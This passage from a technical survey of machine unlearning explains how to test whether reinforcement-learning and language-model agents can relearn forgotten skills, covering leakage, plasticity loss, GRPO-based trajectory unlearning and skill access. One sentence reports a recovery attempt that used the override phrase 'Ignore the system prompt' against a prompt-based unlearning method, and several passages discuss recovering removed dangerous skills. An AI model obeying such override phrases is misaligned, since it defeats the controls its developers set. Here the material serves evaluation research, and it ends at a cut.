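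Retrained models don't always stay at zero. Fazel, Maheri and Haddadi (2026), in *When Forgotten Facts Return*, studied models that store a network of facts about people, places and things, and rank possible facts by how plausible they are. Facts in such a network predict one another, so a model retrained without a fact can partly work it out from the rest, and further training can help it do so. They therefore give the unlearned and retrained models the same further training and define *leakage* as the difference between their gains:

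$$\text{Leak}=\big(M_u^{\text{after}}-M_u^{\text{before}}\big)-\big(M_g^{\text{after}}-M_g^{\text{before}}\big).$$

$M$ measures how highly a model ranks the forgotten facts, where $u$ is the unlearned model and $g$ is the retrained one. For example, using invented numbers, if $M$ rises from 0.10 to 0.30 for the unlearned model and from 0.10 to 0.18 for the retrained one, leakage is 0.12. In one experiment, a model unlearned with an existing method ranked the forgotten facts almost as low as the retrained model did. After further training on other true facts, its leakage was about as large as the amount the method had originally removed.

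A gridworld agent is more like these networks of facts than like the biographies, because what it learns in one grid helps in another. A tester could let the unlearned agent practise only in grids 2 to 20, measure its return in grid 1 at intervals, and subtract the gain a never-exposed agent makes with the same practice. If unlearning had mostly disturbed the habit of heading for the goal, this practice might repair the habit without any steps in grid 1. Among the methods for agents, TrajDeleter's convergence training comes closest to this test. It hardly changed the measured forgetting, which is mildly encouraging, but the training was short.

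### Matching the score is not enough

An unlearned agent that behaves like a never-exposed one before relearning may still relearn faster. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, found this in small language models. They trained one model on English and Korean and another, the oracle, on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to imitate the oracle until their outputs were almost identical in both languages. When both models were then trained on Korean, the former bilingual model learned it much faster than the oracle. A model that started with random weights and learned to imitate the oracle was about as slow as the oracle.

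Since the outputs matched, the difference must be in the weights that the bilingual model kept. A tester who has a never-exposed agent should therefore compare its relearning curve, as well as its score, with the unlearned agent's.

These experiments also suggest that thorough removal takes a lot of computation. Lee and colleagues developed a method that partly scrambles an unlearned model's weights and then trains it to imitate the unscrambled version. At the method's strongest setting, the resulting model resisted relearning as well as one retrained on perfectly filtered data, but producing it took 60% to 80% of the computation needed for retraining.

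### Privacy and dangerous skills

For privacy, the never-exposed agent is the right reference. The owner of grid 1 can reasonably ask that the agent keep nothing it learned there, but has no claim on what it learned in the other nineteen grids. If the unlearned agent relearns grid 1 faster than a never-exposed one, it has probably kept something. If it relearns much more slowly, the owner may still be concerned, because the slowness could reveal that the agent was made to forget grid 1. In the example, the unlearned agent takes 60,000 steps and the never-exposed agent takes 40,000. This shows no remaining advantage, but the owner might still ask why the unlearned agent is slower.

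For a dangerous skill, the fresh agent is the better reference, because someone who wants the skill back benefits equally from a memory of the target and from general ability. The unlearned agent in the example would save that person 340,000 of 400,000 steps, which is a poor result. The never-exposed agent would save them 360,000, so even leaving the dangerous material out of training wouldn't have made the agent safe to hand over. The developer would also have to weaken some of the general ability, which would hurt performance on the retained tasks, or keep the weights private.

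A never-exposed agent may not exist for some skills. The robots in Wu and colleagues' Passage task learned to wait at the gap because the reward favoured it, not from a separate set of data. A new team of robots with the same rewards would probably learn to wait too. A fresh agent is always available, but comparing with it can overstate the danger if other capable agents are already public. An attacker would start from the best of those, so the developer should test that agent too.

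## Other causes of fast or slow relearning

Recovery steps measure how fast an agent learns, which depends on more than its memory of the target. An unlearned agent that still has every wall of grid 1 in its weights may relearn slowly because its network has become hard to train or because its policy keeps it away from the goal. An agent with no memory of the grid in its weights may recover quickly because its other skills help or because it kept some old experience elsewhere. An agent never exposed to the target shares the general skill and any difficulty in learning caused by long training, but not the side effects of unlearning.

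### Networks that no longer learn well

Plasticity is a network's ability to keep learning new things after long training. Abbas, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning*, saw it decline in an experiment that resembles a relearning test. They trained Rainbow, a refined version of DQN, on five Atari games in rotation without ever resetting its weights. Each visit to a game lasted 20 million frames, so Rainbow played 80 million frames of the other four before returning to it. In most games, Rainbow learned more slowly and ended with a worse policy with each visit, until it stopped improving.

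The savings formula would give this agent a negative score, as if it remembered less of the game than an agent that had never played it. Abbas and colleagues suspect that the agent both forgot the games and lost some of its ability to learn, but only the loss of learning ability could make it slower than an agent starting from scratch. For later visits, they repeated the learning curve from Rainbow's first visit instead of training a new agent from scratch. A full reset should produce the same curve on average. Each result comes from only five runs, because some experiments took 50 days.

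In the game Alien, the network's weights changed less on every visit even though its errors stayed large. The gradients had shrunk and fewer of the network's units were active. Rainbow uses units called ReLUs, which output zero whenever their input is negative. A unit that outputs zero passes no gradient to its incoming weights, so a unit that always outputs zero can't learn to become active again. Abbas and colleagues reduced the problem with a variant that outputs both the positive and the negative parts of its input, so that one of the two is nearly always active.

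Smaller agents also lose plasticity. Juliani and Ash (2024), in *A Study of Plasticity Loss in On-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the problem in gridworlds as well as in harder games, and several published remedies didn't help or made it worse. Unlearning could plausibly add to the loss. Environment poisoning, for example, trains an agent on one altered environment after another. Abbas and colleagues similarly switched agents between games, but over a far longer time.

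### Agents that never reach the reward

An agent can also have a healthy network and complete knowledge of the target, yet fail to relearn because its own behaviour keeps it from collecting useful experience. The negated Q-table from the earlier example shows how this happens. After each move, Q-learning changes one entry of the table. In the notation of Graham (2023), in *Catastrophic Forgetting in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, the rule is

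$$Q(s,a)\leftarrow Q(s,a)+\alpha\big[r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)\big],$$

where α is the learning rate. Take α = 1, so that each new estimate replaces the old one, and γ = 0.9. The agent stands in the bottom left corner of grid 1, eight moves from the goal, with no walls nearby.

If every move costs a point, the negated values are about 1.39 for left and down, which only bump the agent into the edge, and 0.43 for up and right. When the agent bumps into the edge, the rule lowers that move's value to −1 + 0.9 × 1.39 = 0.25. After one bump in each direction, up and right have the highest values and the agent leaves the corner.

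The reward is *sparse* if the move onto the goal earns ten points and all other moves earn nothing. The negated values are then −4.30 for a bump and −4.78 for up or right. A bump raises its own value to 0.9 × −4.30 = −3.87, and the next bump in the same direction raises it to −3.49. The estimated value of the corner rises each time although the agent has gained nothing, so only random moves can get the agent out. If the agent moves at random 10% of the time, it picks each of the four directions by chance with a probability of 2.5%. At most two directions lead towards the goal, so the chance of eight helpful moves in a row is below one in 25 billion. This agent would almost certainly use up any budget, even though its table still contains a perfect map of the grid.

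An experiment with a simulated robot arm points the same way as that calculation. Grieco, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Exploration and Loss of Plasticity in On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, studied PPO agents whose network chooses an average action, to which the agent adds random noise with standard deviation σ. The learning algorithm also adjusts σ, which often shrinks until the agent hardly varies its actions. They trained an arm with seven joints to reach for targets, locked its first joint, and continued training. When they reset σ to its starting value of 1, the agents solved the changed task within about 100 training iterations, or 9.8 million environment steps. Agents that kept their small σ did far worse, averaged over 30 seeds. Resetting σ doesn't change the network's weights, so all the agents began the changed task with the same knowledge.

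The advantage carried over to a real robot arm, where the average score was 0.045 with the reset and between −0.009 and −0.013 without it. Grieco and colleagues tested only one trained policy per method on the arm, using 50 target points, so their very small p-values show that those particular policies differ, but the simulations are better evidence about the methods.

A small σ also makes the network harder to train. Under fairly mild assumptions, Grieco and colleagues proved that as σ shrinks, the gradients grow at least in proportion to 1/σ and the sharpest curvature of the loss at least in proportion to 1/σ². If σ falls from 1 to 0.1, the gradients become about ten times as large and the curvature about a hundred times as large, so updates that used to be safe can overshoot.

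Grieco and colleagues think this explains a well-known result by Dohare and colleagues (2024), who trained a simulated four-legged robot while changing the friction of the ground every two million steps. The robot's reward collapsed under ordinary PPO, but not when a penalty kept the weights small. Grieco and colleagues repeated the experiment with 100 seeds and found that σ collapsed along with the reward. When they made σ in ordinary PPO take the same values over training as it had under the penalty, the agent performed about as well as it did with the penalty. They conclude that σ fully explains why such remedies work, but this is too broad because they matched σ to only one remedy. The explanation also can't apply to Rainbow, which has no σ.

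### Measuring the ability to learn

Internal symptoms are a poor guide to lost plasticity because they differ between agents. Gradients shrank in Abbas and colleagues' experiment, and *The Rank and Gradient Lost in Non-stationarity* (2026) names weakening gradients as one of two causes of plasticity loss, but in Grieco and colleagues' theory the gradients grow. A tester can instead check for lost plasticity by giving the agent something new to learn.

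The new task should have little in common with the target or the retained tasks, and a fresh agent should need about as many steps to learn it as to learn the target. Suppose a fresh agent needs 20,000 steps for either. If the unlearned agent takes 60,000 steps to relearn grid 1 and 60,000 to learn the new task, it learns slowly in general. If it still takes 60,000 steps to relearn grid 1 but only 20,000 to learn the new task, the difficulty is specific to grid 1. Training the original agent on the new task shows whether it already learned slowly before the unlearning.

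Bordne and Biedenkapp (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Impact of Plasticity Loss on Reinforcement Learning in Stochastic Environments*, use a faster test that needs no second environment. They take the network's current outputs $f_\theta(x)$, add a random offset to each, and train the network briefly to produce the shifted values:

$$y=f_\theta(x)+\sin(\varepsilon),\qquad \mathcal{P}=\frac{L_{\text{before}}-L_{\text{after}}}{L_{\text{before}}}.$$

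Here ε is a random number between 0 and 2π, and $L$ is the average squared error. The plasticity $\mathcal{P}$ is the share of the error that the network removes in a fixed number of updates. Because the offsets start from the network's own outputs, the error before training is about 0.5 whatever the network has learned. A network that reduces the error to 0.1 has a plasticity of 0.8. The tester should run the test on a copy of the network, since the training changes the weights.

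Bordne and Biedenkapp applied the test to agents controlling three simulated robots, with noise added to what the agents observed. When a four-legged robot had to run, most agents that did no better than chance had lost almost all plasticity. In an easier task with a walking robot, however, agents with less plasticity did slightly better. A low value is therefore a reason to suspect that low plasticity explains a slow recovery, but it doesn't prove it.

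They also found that in the noisiest version of the running task, the standard agent's Q-values grew out of control and training never recovered. A relearning test could fail in the same way, so the tester should record the largest Q-value throughout and look for runs where it explodes.

### Fast recovery with nothing remembered

Skills from the retained tasks can make relearning fast, and comparison with the never-exposed agent measures how much they contribute. That contribution is hard to predict from how similar the tasks look. Abbas and colleagues also rotated Rainbow through different modes of a single game. In Freeway, it recovered faster and performed better each time it returned to a mode. In Breakout, it got worse, although the modes look much alike in both games. Graham tested the effect of similarity with simple Q-learning agents that moved through networks of connected points.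 Over a hundred trials, the similarity of a new task had no statistically significant effect of its own on how much the agent forgot of the old one. Graham measured forgetting, not relearning, but the result suggests that a formula based on task similarity is unlikely to replace the never-exposed agent.

The decremental method, which pushes the target's Q-values towards zero, may speed up relearning by encouraging exploration, independently of anything the agent remembers. In a larger grid with the goal 20 moves away, the true Q-value of the best first move is about −7.3, because the agent loses a point on each of 19 moves before it receives a heavily discounted reward. An agent with Q-values of 0 therefore overestimates every move. If it tries one with α = 1, that move's value drops to −1 + 0.9 × 0 = −1, which is lower than the value of the three untried moves. The agent therefore tries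 every direction on a square before repeating one, so it explores thoroughly even without random moves.

A never-exposed agent may already have realistic values of around −7 in the same grid, which makes it less likely to try other actions. The unlearned agent could then recover sooner and appear to remember the target. A fresh network also usually starts with values near zero, so a comparison with a fresh agent wouldn't reveal this advantage. The effect is inferred from the update rule, not measured. It is probably weaker in a network than in a table, because lowering one value in a network also lowers the values of similar squares.

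A tester could check for this effect by adding 7 to all of the never-exposed agent's Q-values before the test. Every action gains the same amount, so the agent's choices stay the same at first, but the change makes it about as optimistic as the unlearned agent. If it then recovers as quickly, the unlearned agent's lead came from exploration.

Stored experience can also help an agent relearn after it has lost everything in its weights, so each relearning run should start with an empty store. The random walk in the decremental method, for example, leaves true records of the target in the store. Bordne and Biedenkapp gave some agents random weights every 200,000 steps but let them keep their store. On the two harder tasks, these agents generally finished ahead of agents that had kept their weights.

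Poisoning would leave false records in the store, which could slow relearning instead. These records can affect an agent for a long time. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that agents replay early experience more often than later experience because the store fills gradually. It cites work by Nikishin and colleagues (2022) in which excessive updates during 100 early steps harmed an agent for hundreds of thousands of steps afterwards.

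Optimizer state left over from unlearning can also speed up or slow down relearning. Adam, the usual choice, divides each update by a running estimate of the size of recent gradients. If the gradients at the end of unlearning were a thousandth as large as those at the start of relearning, Adam's first update with its common settings is about three times as large as it would be after a reset. After a dozen updates in the same direction, updates are more than six times the normal size. If the last unlearning gradients were ten times as large as the new ones, updates soon settle at about a tenth of the normal size and are still only a sixth after 1,000 updates. Neither effect involves the agent's knowledge, and resetting Adam before relearning removes both.

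### Relearning a deleted grammar

These causes are hard to separate in a real agent, because nobody knows exactly what it has learned. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-Tuning of Language Models* by teaching a small language model an artificial grammar. They used supervised learning, in which the model predicts the next symbol of a given text, so it takes no actions, collects no rewards and doesn't have to explore. Their experiment can therefore isolate the role of the weights, but it can't measure how exploration would change the relearning time.

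The grammar starts with one symbol, the *root*. A rule replaces it with two symbols, further rules replace each of those with two more, and after four levels the sequence has 16 symbols. There are 24 different symbols, and in the main experiment each has six alternative rules at every level, which work like synonyms. After a million training steps, Luo and colleagues continued training on sequences that used only three of the six. The other three, the "deleted" rules, stopped appearing, but the researchers never penalised them.

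The share of deleted rules in the model's own sequences fell quickly from half to almost zero. To test whether the model still represented these rules, Luo and colleagues used a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that predicts a symbol of the grammar from the network's internal activity. They trained the probe on sequences with kept rules and tested it on sequences in which a deleted rule produced the symbol. The probe can succeed only if the network still represents the deleted rule in the same way as its synonyms. It failed only after orders of magnitude more training than the model took to stop using the deleted rules.

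The two changes have different causes. The model stops using the rules because the training data push its weights consistently in one direction. With a learning rate η, consistent pushes move a weight by about $\eta t$ in $t$ steps, while random pushes partly cancel and move it by about $\eta\sqrt{t}$. Cutting the learning rate to a third should therefore make a consistent change take three times as long and a random one nine times as long. In the experiments, the time until the model stopped using the rules fit the prediction for consistent pushes. The time until the probe failed fit the prediction for random ones, so the internal representations seem to have degraded through accumulated noise.

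For the relearning test, Luo and colleagues took copies of the model from many points in this process, reset the Adam optimiser, and trained the copies on the full grammar again. They measured relearning time for each level of the grammar as the number of training steps until deleted rules made up 45% of the rules used at that level (the share in the full grammar is 50%). For comparison, they trained a randomly initialised model of the same design in the same way.

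The longer the model had trained without the deleted rules, the longer it took to relearn them. This increase began while the probe could still decode the rules almost perfectly, so loss of the representations can't explain it. During that period the model assigned lower and lower probabilities to the deleted rules, so there was more suppression to undo.

| Start of relearning | Can the probe read the deleted rules? | Bottom level | Middle two levels | Root |
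|---|---|---|---|---|
| After the model stops using the rules | Yes | Slower than from random weights | Faster | Faster, by the largest factor |
| At the end of the long training | No | Slower | Slower | Faster |

At the bottom level, the model had negative savings even while its knowledge was intact. Those rules are so easy that a random network learns them in fewer steps than the model needs to undo the suppression. The higher levels are hard to learn from scratch, so the surviving knowledge saves more steps than undoing the suppression takes. A relearning test is thus more informative when the target is difficult for a fresh agent. These relearning times come from a single seed, and Luo and colleagues counted a level as relearned when it first reached 45%, without requiring it to stay there.

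A model trained on English and French and then on English alone showed a similar result. It stopped writing French within 100 steps, but it recovered almost at once if French returned to the training data at that point. After 1,000 or more steps of English, it needed nearly as much training to relearn French as a model trained only on English needed to learn it. The English-only model still learned French faster than a randomly initialized network, presumably because the two languages share much structure.

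### What internal measurements add

A probe can reveal knowledge that an agent doesn't use, but it should look for something absent from the agent's observation, such as which door hides a key. If a gridworld agent can see the walls, a probe may find them in its activity even if the agent doesn't remember them. The tester should also try the probe on a never-exposed agent.

In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) wanted to know whether internal measurements can predict, before retraining, if a language model will recover. For each layer, they found the two directions in which the original model's activity varies most and measured how far unlearning had moved the average activity in those directions. The average of these distances over the layers is one of their measures, the mean PCA distance. The table shows results for a model given 100 unlearning requests in a row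 at different learning rates. Its original accuracy on the material to be forgotten was 78.9%, and the relearning used that same material.

| Learning rate of unlearning | Accuracy after unlearning | Mean PCA distance after unlearning | Accuracy after relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 9.6 | 80.8% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 11.5 | 80.0% |
| 0.00003 | About 0% | 133.2 | 2.1% |

The distance clearly distinguishes the model that didn't recover, which accuracy can't always do. With another unlearning method, which trains the model on random answers, accuracy fell to 0.1% at the middle learning rate and 0.0% at the highest, but relearning raised it to 80.8% and only 4.3%, respectively.

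However, the model with the distance of 133.2 had also lost nearly all its accuracy on the material it was supposed to retain, which fell from 65.5% originally to 1.8% after relearning. The distance reflected this damage, which a developer could also have found by testing the retained tasks.

Xu, Yue and colleagues report one "seemingly irreversible" case in which most of the other abilities survived. In that case, a more selective method lowered accuracy on the unwanted material to 37.8%, and retraining raised it only to 46.9%, but the retraining used retained material, not the forgotten material. In their main experiments, retraining on even a tenth of the forgotten material was enough to restore performance. The mean PCA distance in the selective case was 11.8, almost the same as the 11.5 of another model that recovered completely when retrained on the forgotten material. So the distance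 doesn't distinguish lasting, targeted loss from reversible loss. The researchers limit its predictions to a fixed amount and source of retraining data, and recommend combining such measurements with relearning tests.

### Controls for a relearning test

The tester should apply each control to both the unlearned agent and the comparison agents. Recorded demonstrations are especially useful after a failed run because they give every agent the same experience, including the reward the unlearned agent may never find on its own.

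| Control | What it can reveal | Result to look for | Limitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unrelated new task that a fresh agent finds as hard as the target | Lost plasticity | The unlearned agent is slow on the new task too | Tasks of equal difficulty are hard to find |
| The same recorded demonstrations for every agent, in place of exploration | A policy that avoids the reward, or optimistic starting values | The difference between the agents shrinks or disappears | The result no longer includes the cost of finding the reward |
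| A reset optimizer and an empty store of experience | Help or hindrance from records outside the weights | Recovery steps change after the reset | Someone who obtains the agent may obtain these records too |
| Probes of the network's internal activity | Knowledge that the agent has but doesn't use | The probe succeeds on the unlearned agent but not on a never-exposed one | A failed probe doesn't prove that the knowledge is gone |
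| Several learning algorithms and exploration settings | Results that depend on how the agent relearns | The order of the agents changes with the algorithm | Each added algorithm needs its own full set of runs |

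## Forgetting and relearning in language-model agents

A language-model agent reads a text description of its situation, writes out some reasoning, and ends with a command, such as "go to dresser 1" or a line of code to run. The environment returns text, and the cycle repeats until the agent finishes the task or runs out of turns. Each command and its result count as one environment step, like a move in a gridworld, even if the agent writes a long passage of reasoning before the command.

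Researchers have studied forgetting in language-model agents and in language models that do part of an agent's work, such as planning a series of tool calls. In some experiments they made the model forget on purpose, and in others the model lost one skill while learning another.

### Learning from a group of attempts

GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization, is a common way to train such agents. The agent attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm compares each attempt's reward $r$ with the rest of the group:

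$$A=\frac{r-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where μ is the group's average reward and σ its standard deviation. The result $A$ is the attempt's *advantage*. Training makes every action in an attempt more likely if the advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. When all the attempts earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the agent learns nothing from that task.

### Steering an agent away from one route

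Shi and Wang (2026), in *Trajectory Unlearning on LLM-based Agents*, use this comparison to make an agent forget a particular sequence of actions. In their example, someone plants a record in the training data in which an agent puts an alarm clock on a desk but runs a microwave on the way. The attempt earns the full reward because it succeeds, so an agent trained on it may also learn to run the microwave. The developer can't forbid the microwave, because other tasks need it, so the target is the whole trajectory. The agent should still complete the task by another route, so its return stays high after successful unlearning, as with TrajDeleter.

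Their method, GiRPO, places the unwanted trajectory in the group as if the agent had just produced it.

1. The agent attempts the target task several times. The developer discards any attempt that repeats the unwanted trajectory exactly.
2. The developer adds the unwanted trajectory to the group and gives it a reward $r^f$ that is δ lower than the worst real attempt.
3. The algorithm calculates μ and σ from the real attempts alone.
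4. It calculates the unwanted trajectory's advantage from the same μ and σ, but never lets it fall below a limit −λ:

$$A^f=\max\left(\frac{r^f-\mu}{\sigma},\,-\lambda\right).$$

5. The agent trains on the whole group. In the retained tasks it trains by ordinary GRPO, with a penalty for drifting from the original agent.

Shi and Wang illustrate the calculation with four successful attempts that each earn 10, with δ and λ both set to 0.1.

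| Calculation | Advantage of each real attempt | Advantage of the unwanted trajectory |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO without the unwanted trajectory | 0 | – |
| GRPO with the unwanted trajectory in the group | +0.5 | −2.0 |
| GiRPO | 0 | −0.1 |

In the middle row, the five rewards have an average of 9.98 and a standard deviation of 0.04. Each real attempt is 0.02 above the average, which gives an advantage of +0.5, and the unwanted trajectory is 0.08 below it, which gives −2.0. Ordinary GRPO would reinforce the four real attempts only because the developer had added a worse trajectory to the group. A larger δ wouldn't change these advantages, since the standard deviation grows in proportion.

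GiRPO avoids this by leaving the unwanted trajectory out of μ and σ. But if the agent always completes a task, σ is then zero, and the unwanted trajectory's advantage would be enormous without the limit. For these tasks, λ alone therefore sets the strength of the unlearning. Shi and Wang's further experiments vary δ and λ, so they don't show how much the separate normalisation matters in practice.

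GiRPO was tested in ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, on a three-billion-parameter model that had already learned the chores through reinforcement learning. In one experiment, the unlearning target was all 650 tasks that involve cleaning an object, with one unwanted trajectory for each task.

| Agent | Exact repeats of the unwanted trajectory | Success in cleaning tasks | Success in other tasks |
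|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 33.9% | 91.5% | 87.3% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.2% | 0.9% | 76.6% |
| GRPO on the other tasks only | 23.4% | 92.2% | 90.6% |
| GiRPO | 1.4% | 88.4% | 88.5% |

Gradient ascent, which trains the model to make the text of the unwanted trajectory less likely, left the agent unable to clean anything. GiRPO nearly eliminated the exact repeats but lowered the success rate by about three points. In WebShop, a simulated online shop, GiRPO reduced the repeats from 19.4% to 3.9% for a seven-billion-parameter model, and success in the target tasks rose from 68.1% to 76.2%. The extra practice probably explains this gain, since GiRPO also continues to reward successful purchases and forgetting a route is unlikely to improve the agent's shopping.

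Exact repeats are easy to prevent. GRPO on the other tasks contains no unlearning signal, yet it cut repeats by almost a third when the target was cleaning tasks and by about half when it was heating tasks. Shi and Wang print an example in which the original agent goes to the dresser, takes the alarm clock, goes to the desk and puts it down. According to the captions, the unlearned agent first visits and opens an empty drawer, then repeats the same four actions in order. This counts as complete forgetting, as would opening a drawer and then running the hidden microwave.

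Shi and Wang also had another language model judge how similar the strategies were, which catches such cases better. In the cleaning tasks, similarity fell from 83.0% to 60.5%.

Shi and Wang also compared the 595 cleaning tasks whose unwanted trajectory had succeeded with the 55 whose trajectory had failed. After unlearning, the agent succeeded in 92.9% of attempts at the first set and 40% at the second. They conclude that forgetting a successful route somewhat reduces the agent's ability, while forgetting a failed one helps. But the starting points were 100% and 0% because they sorted the tasks by outcome. Any agent whose results vary by chance will tend to do worse on tasks chosen because it once succeeded, and better on tasks chosen because it once failed. Running the original agent again on both sets would show how much of the change came from unlearning.

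GiRPO has not been tested for relearning. Shi and Wang leave recovery by further training to future work, although they describe changing the weights as more durable than blocking the behaviour from outside. They report one recovery attempt, on a rival method that lists the unwanted trajectory in the agent's instructions and leaves the weights unchanged. Adding "Ignore the system prompt" raised exact repeats in the cleaning tasks from 29.4% to 31.2%, but the instructions had barely worked, so there was little to undo.

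A relearning test for GiRPO would need its own reward. The normal reward is the same for every successful route, so ordinary retraining might never bring back the unwanted route, even if the agent still remembered it. A tester could reward only that route and count the environment steps until the agent takes it as often as it did before unlearning. The tester could then compare this count with the steps needed to learn an equally long route that the agent had never favoured. If the agent learned both equally fast, it would have kept little trace of its old preference.

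### Teaching a model what it was made to forget

In *Simulating Novice Students Using Machine Unlearning and Relearning in Large Language Models*, Song, Guo and Lin (2026) made a model forget a subject so that someone could teach it again. People learn by explaining things to a beginner, but a capable model told to act like a beginner tends to drift into expert answers. Song and colleagues therefore tried to make the model actually worse at the subject.

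They tested unlearning in Mistral-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, using 2,074 multiple-choice questions about Python. For 16 common topics, they trained the model towards plausible wrong answers on 10% to 50% of the questions, then tested it on other questions about the same topics. Accuracy was about 85% for the original model, about 75% after unlearning on 10% of the questions, and below 50% once the share reached 40%.

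They then retrained the model in two ways. The first was ordinary training on the forgotten questions and their correct answers, using as many questions as they had used for the unlearning. The second was a dialogue with a coach. In each round, the unlearned model answered a question and explained its choice, and a second model judged the answer. If the answer was poor, a third model, DeepSeek-V3.2, explained the mistake. Song and colleagues updated the unlearned model's weights on this dialogue and had it retry the question.

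Both kinds of retraining raised accuracy at every level of unlearning, but neither restored it to the original model's level. The remaining gap was wider after 30% to 50% unlearning. For one topic, error handling in programs, Song and colleagues also plot the model's answers round by round. After 10% unlearning, the model began to recover in the early rounds. After 30% and 50%, it gave only occasional correct answers for a long time and improved late.

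This chart is close to a relearning curve, because each round is one action by the model and one response to it. Song and colleagues don't set a recovery threshold or report how many rounds the model needed to reach one, but that number should be easy to work out from their records of the dialogues.

A round of coaching also gives the model far more information than an ordinary environment step, because the coach explains the right idea instead of just giving a reward that measures how well the model did. The model then retries the same question, so a correct second answer may reflect memory of the explanation more than a recovered understanding of the topic.

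The model may have recovered slowly after heavy unlearning because it had lost more knowledge or, as after environment poisoning, because it had more false answers to overcome. Comparing it with a model never exposed to Python would help distinguish these explanations, but such a model is hard to find because so much ordinary training text contains Python. Using an invented programming language would solve this problem.

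### Skills that return when someone names them

Song and colleagues had to change the model's weights to bring its answers back. In *When Skills Remain but Access Fails*, Qiu, Tang and colleagues (2026) restored lost skills by adding a name to the request.

Qwen3-8B, an eight-billion-parameter model, was taught 100 skills in five families, one family after another. Given a user's request, the model had to write a complete workflow in a single answer, with the right tools, inputs and order. The answer counted as a success only if every part was correct. The experiment therefore tests an agent's planning but not interaction over many turns.

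Qiu and colleagues tracked what happened to the second family of skills, speech and language, when the model began to learn the third. They compared supervised training, GRPO and SKILL0, a method that gradually withdraws the written instructions for each skill. The training was not intended to remove the old skills. At various points they tested the model on 408 requests, with and without the "skill address", the exact name of the skill or skills the request called for.

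| Training method | Unaided success before the new family | Updates until unaided success reached 0% | Success with the name at that point | Success with the name after further training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 77.5% | 8 | 77.0% | 58.8% |
| GRPO | 84.3% | 6 | 84.1% | 57.6% |
| SKILL0 | 84.1% | 10 | 77.7% | 0% |

Within ten updates, the model went from answering most requests correctly to answering none, but it did almost as well as before when given the name. Further training on the new family also reduced its success with the name, to zero under SKILL0. Qiu and colleagues conclude that the model first loses access to a skill and later loses the ability to carry it out.

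The name reveals part of the answer because the workflow has to include it. As a check, Qiu and colleagues supplied the name to the original model, which had learned none of the skills. That model chose the right skill for 92.65% of the requests but never produced a fully correct workflow, so some of what the trained model regained must have come from its training.

They also gave the original model both the name and the "fields", presumably the labels of the inputs that each skill expects, and it succeeded on 70.1% of the same requests. In a separate test, a trained model whose unaided success had fallen to zero reached 69.85% with the name alone. That model may have retained less than it seems, since much of what survived could be knowledge of how to fill in the fields. The 84.1% under GRPO is harder to explain this way.

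The ability to carry out a skill doesn't fade evenly either. Qiu and colleagues trained another model on all five families with Learning without Forgetting, a method that tries to keep the model's old outputs stable. Unaided success was 0% on each of the first four families. Supplying the names raised it by 58 percentage points for the second family and 74 for the fourth, but by about one point for the first and not at all for the third. How long ago the model learned each family can't alone explain these differences, since it learned the third after the second.

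Giving the model the names required no new training, so a model could pass an unlearning test by scoring zero without hints and still recover the skill in zero environment steps once it had them. A tester should try such hints before training the agent and report the result separately.

Qiu and colleagues' remedy illustrates the distinction between access and ability. They train a small add-on to the network for each family, freeze it, and use a simple classifier to choose the add-on for each request. This kept average success at about 66% across all five families. If a developer deleted a family from the classifier, the model would seem to have forgotten that family, although the add-on would be intact. Deleting the add-on would remove what that training had added.

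### Forgetting tasks that the agent no longer practises

An agent may also lose skills during a much longer training run in its own field. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained two language models, with four and nine billion parameters, on 7,500 software repair tasks. In each task, the agent receives a bug report, inspects and edits the program's files, and earns a reward of 1 if the program then passes a set of tests. Once all eight attempts in a group had succeeded, Liu and colleagues permanently removed the task, because the agent learns nothing from a group with equal rewards.

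The smaller agent's score on SWE-bench Verified, a separate set of repair tasks, peaked at 64.2% after 250 training updates and fell by 8.6 points over the next 200. The training reward barely showed this decline. With $D$ tasks in total, $m$ of them retired, and an average reward $\bar r$ on the rest, Liu and colleagues had calculated it as

$$\tilde r=\frac{m+(D-m)\,\bar r}{D},$$

which counts every retired task as solved. After 450 updates this gave 0.614, but 48% of the tasks had been retired and the real average on the others was only 0.258.

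Liu and colleagues tested whether the agent could still do the retired tasks by running 900 of them with the weights frozen, at update 350 and again at update 500. The smaller agent's average reward fell from about 0.95 to about 0.85 on tasks from each of three sources. The larger agent's average reward stayed at about 0.97 on its own retired tasks.

The agent had mastered most of its retired tasks before it got worse at them. They averaged 0.95 when Liu and colleagues tested them again at update 350. An agent that solves a task 80% of the time has a 17% chance of succeeding eight times in a row, so it could have retired many tasks by luck, but those tasks would have scored about 0.8 in the retest.

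Part of the loss came from malformed or cut-off output. In 1,200 attempts at tasks from one source, R2E-Gym, the number that ended in a malformed command or a cut-off response rose from 3 to 28. These attempts score −1, while an ordinary failure scores 0. Even if all 25 additional attempts would otherwise have succeeded, they explain only about 4 of the 10 points lost. The success rate fell by about 8 points, from roughly 95.5% to 87.4%.

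Malformed output can do much more damage. In an earlier experiment, Liu and colleagues trained the smaller agent repeatedly on the same 160 tasks, so it never stopped practising any of them. With one published training recipe, its reward rose to about 70% and then collapsed by the eleventh pass. A version with stricter rules for earning a reward reached 74.5% but began to collapse at the 42nd pass, again with malformed output. After they checked the raw format of every response and corrected several inconsistencies between the programs that generate attempts and the one that trains on them, the agent averaged 95.8% over passes 200 to 230. A tester should therefore record why each attempt failed, because an agent that has forgotten how to close a tool call can score as badly as one that has forgotten how to fix the bug but may need far less practice to recover.

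Liu and colleagues suspect that the smaller model lacks the capacity to keep its old skills while it learns the hardest remaining tasks. The comparison partly supports this, because both agents retired tasks at nearly the same rate and most of the retired tasks were the same. But it covers only two models, and differences other than size may also matter.

The repeated tests measure what the smaller agent had forgotten, but not how quickly it could relearn it. Liu and colleagues suggest practising retired tasks again to remedy the forgetting, and this would also be a good test of relearning. They saved each agent every 50 updates, so most of the comparison agents already exist. The version from update 350 sets the recovery threshold, and the model from before reinforcement learning can serve as the starting point for measuring savings.

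### Borrowing from earlier versions of the agent

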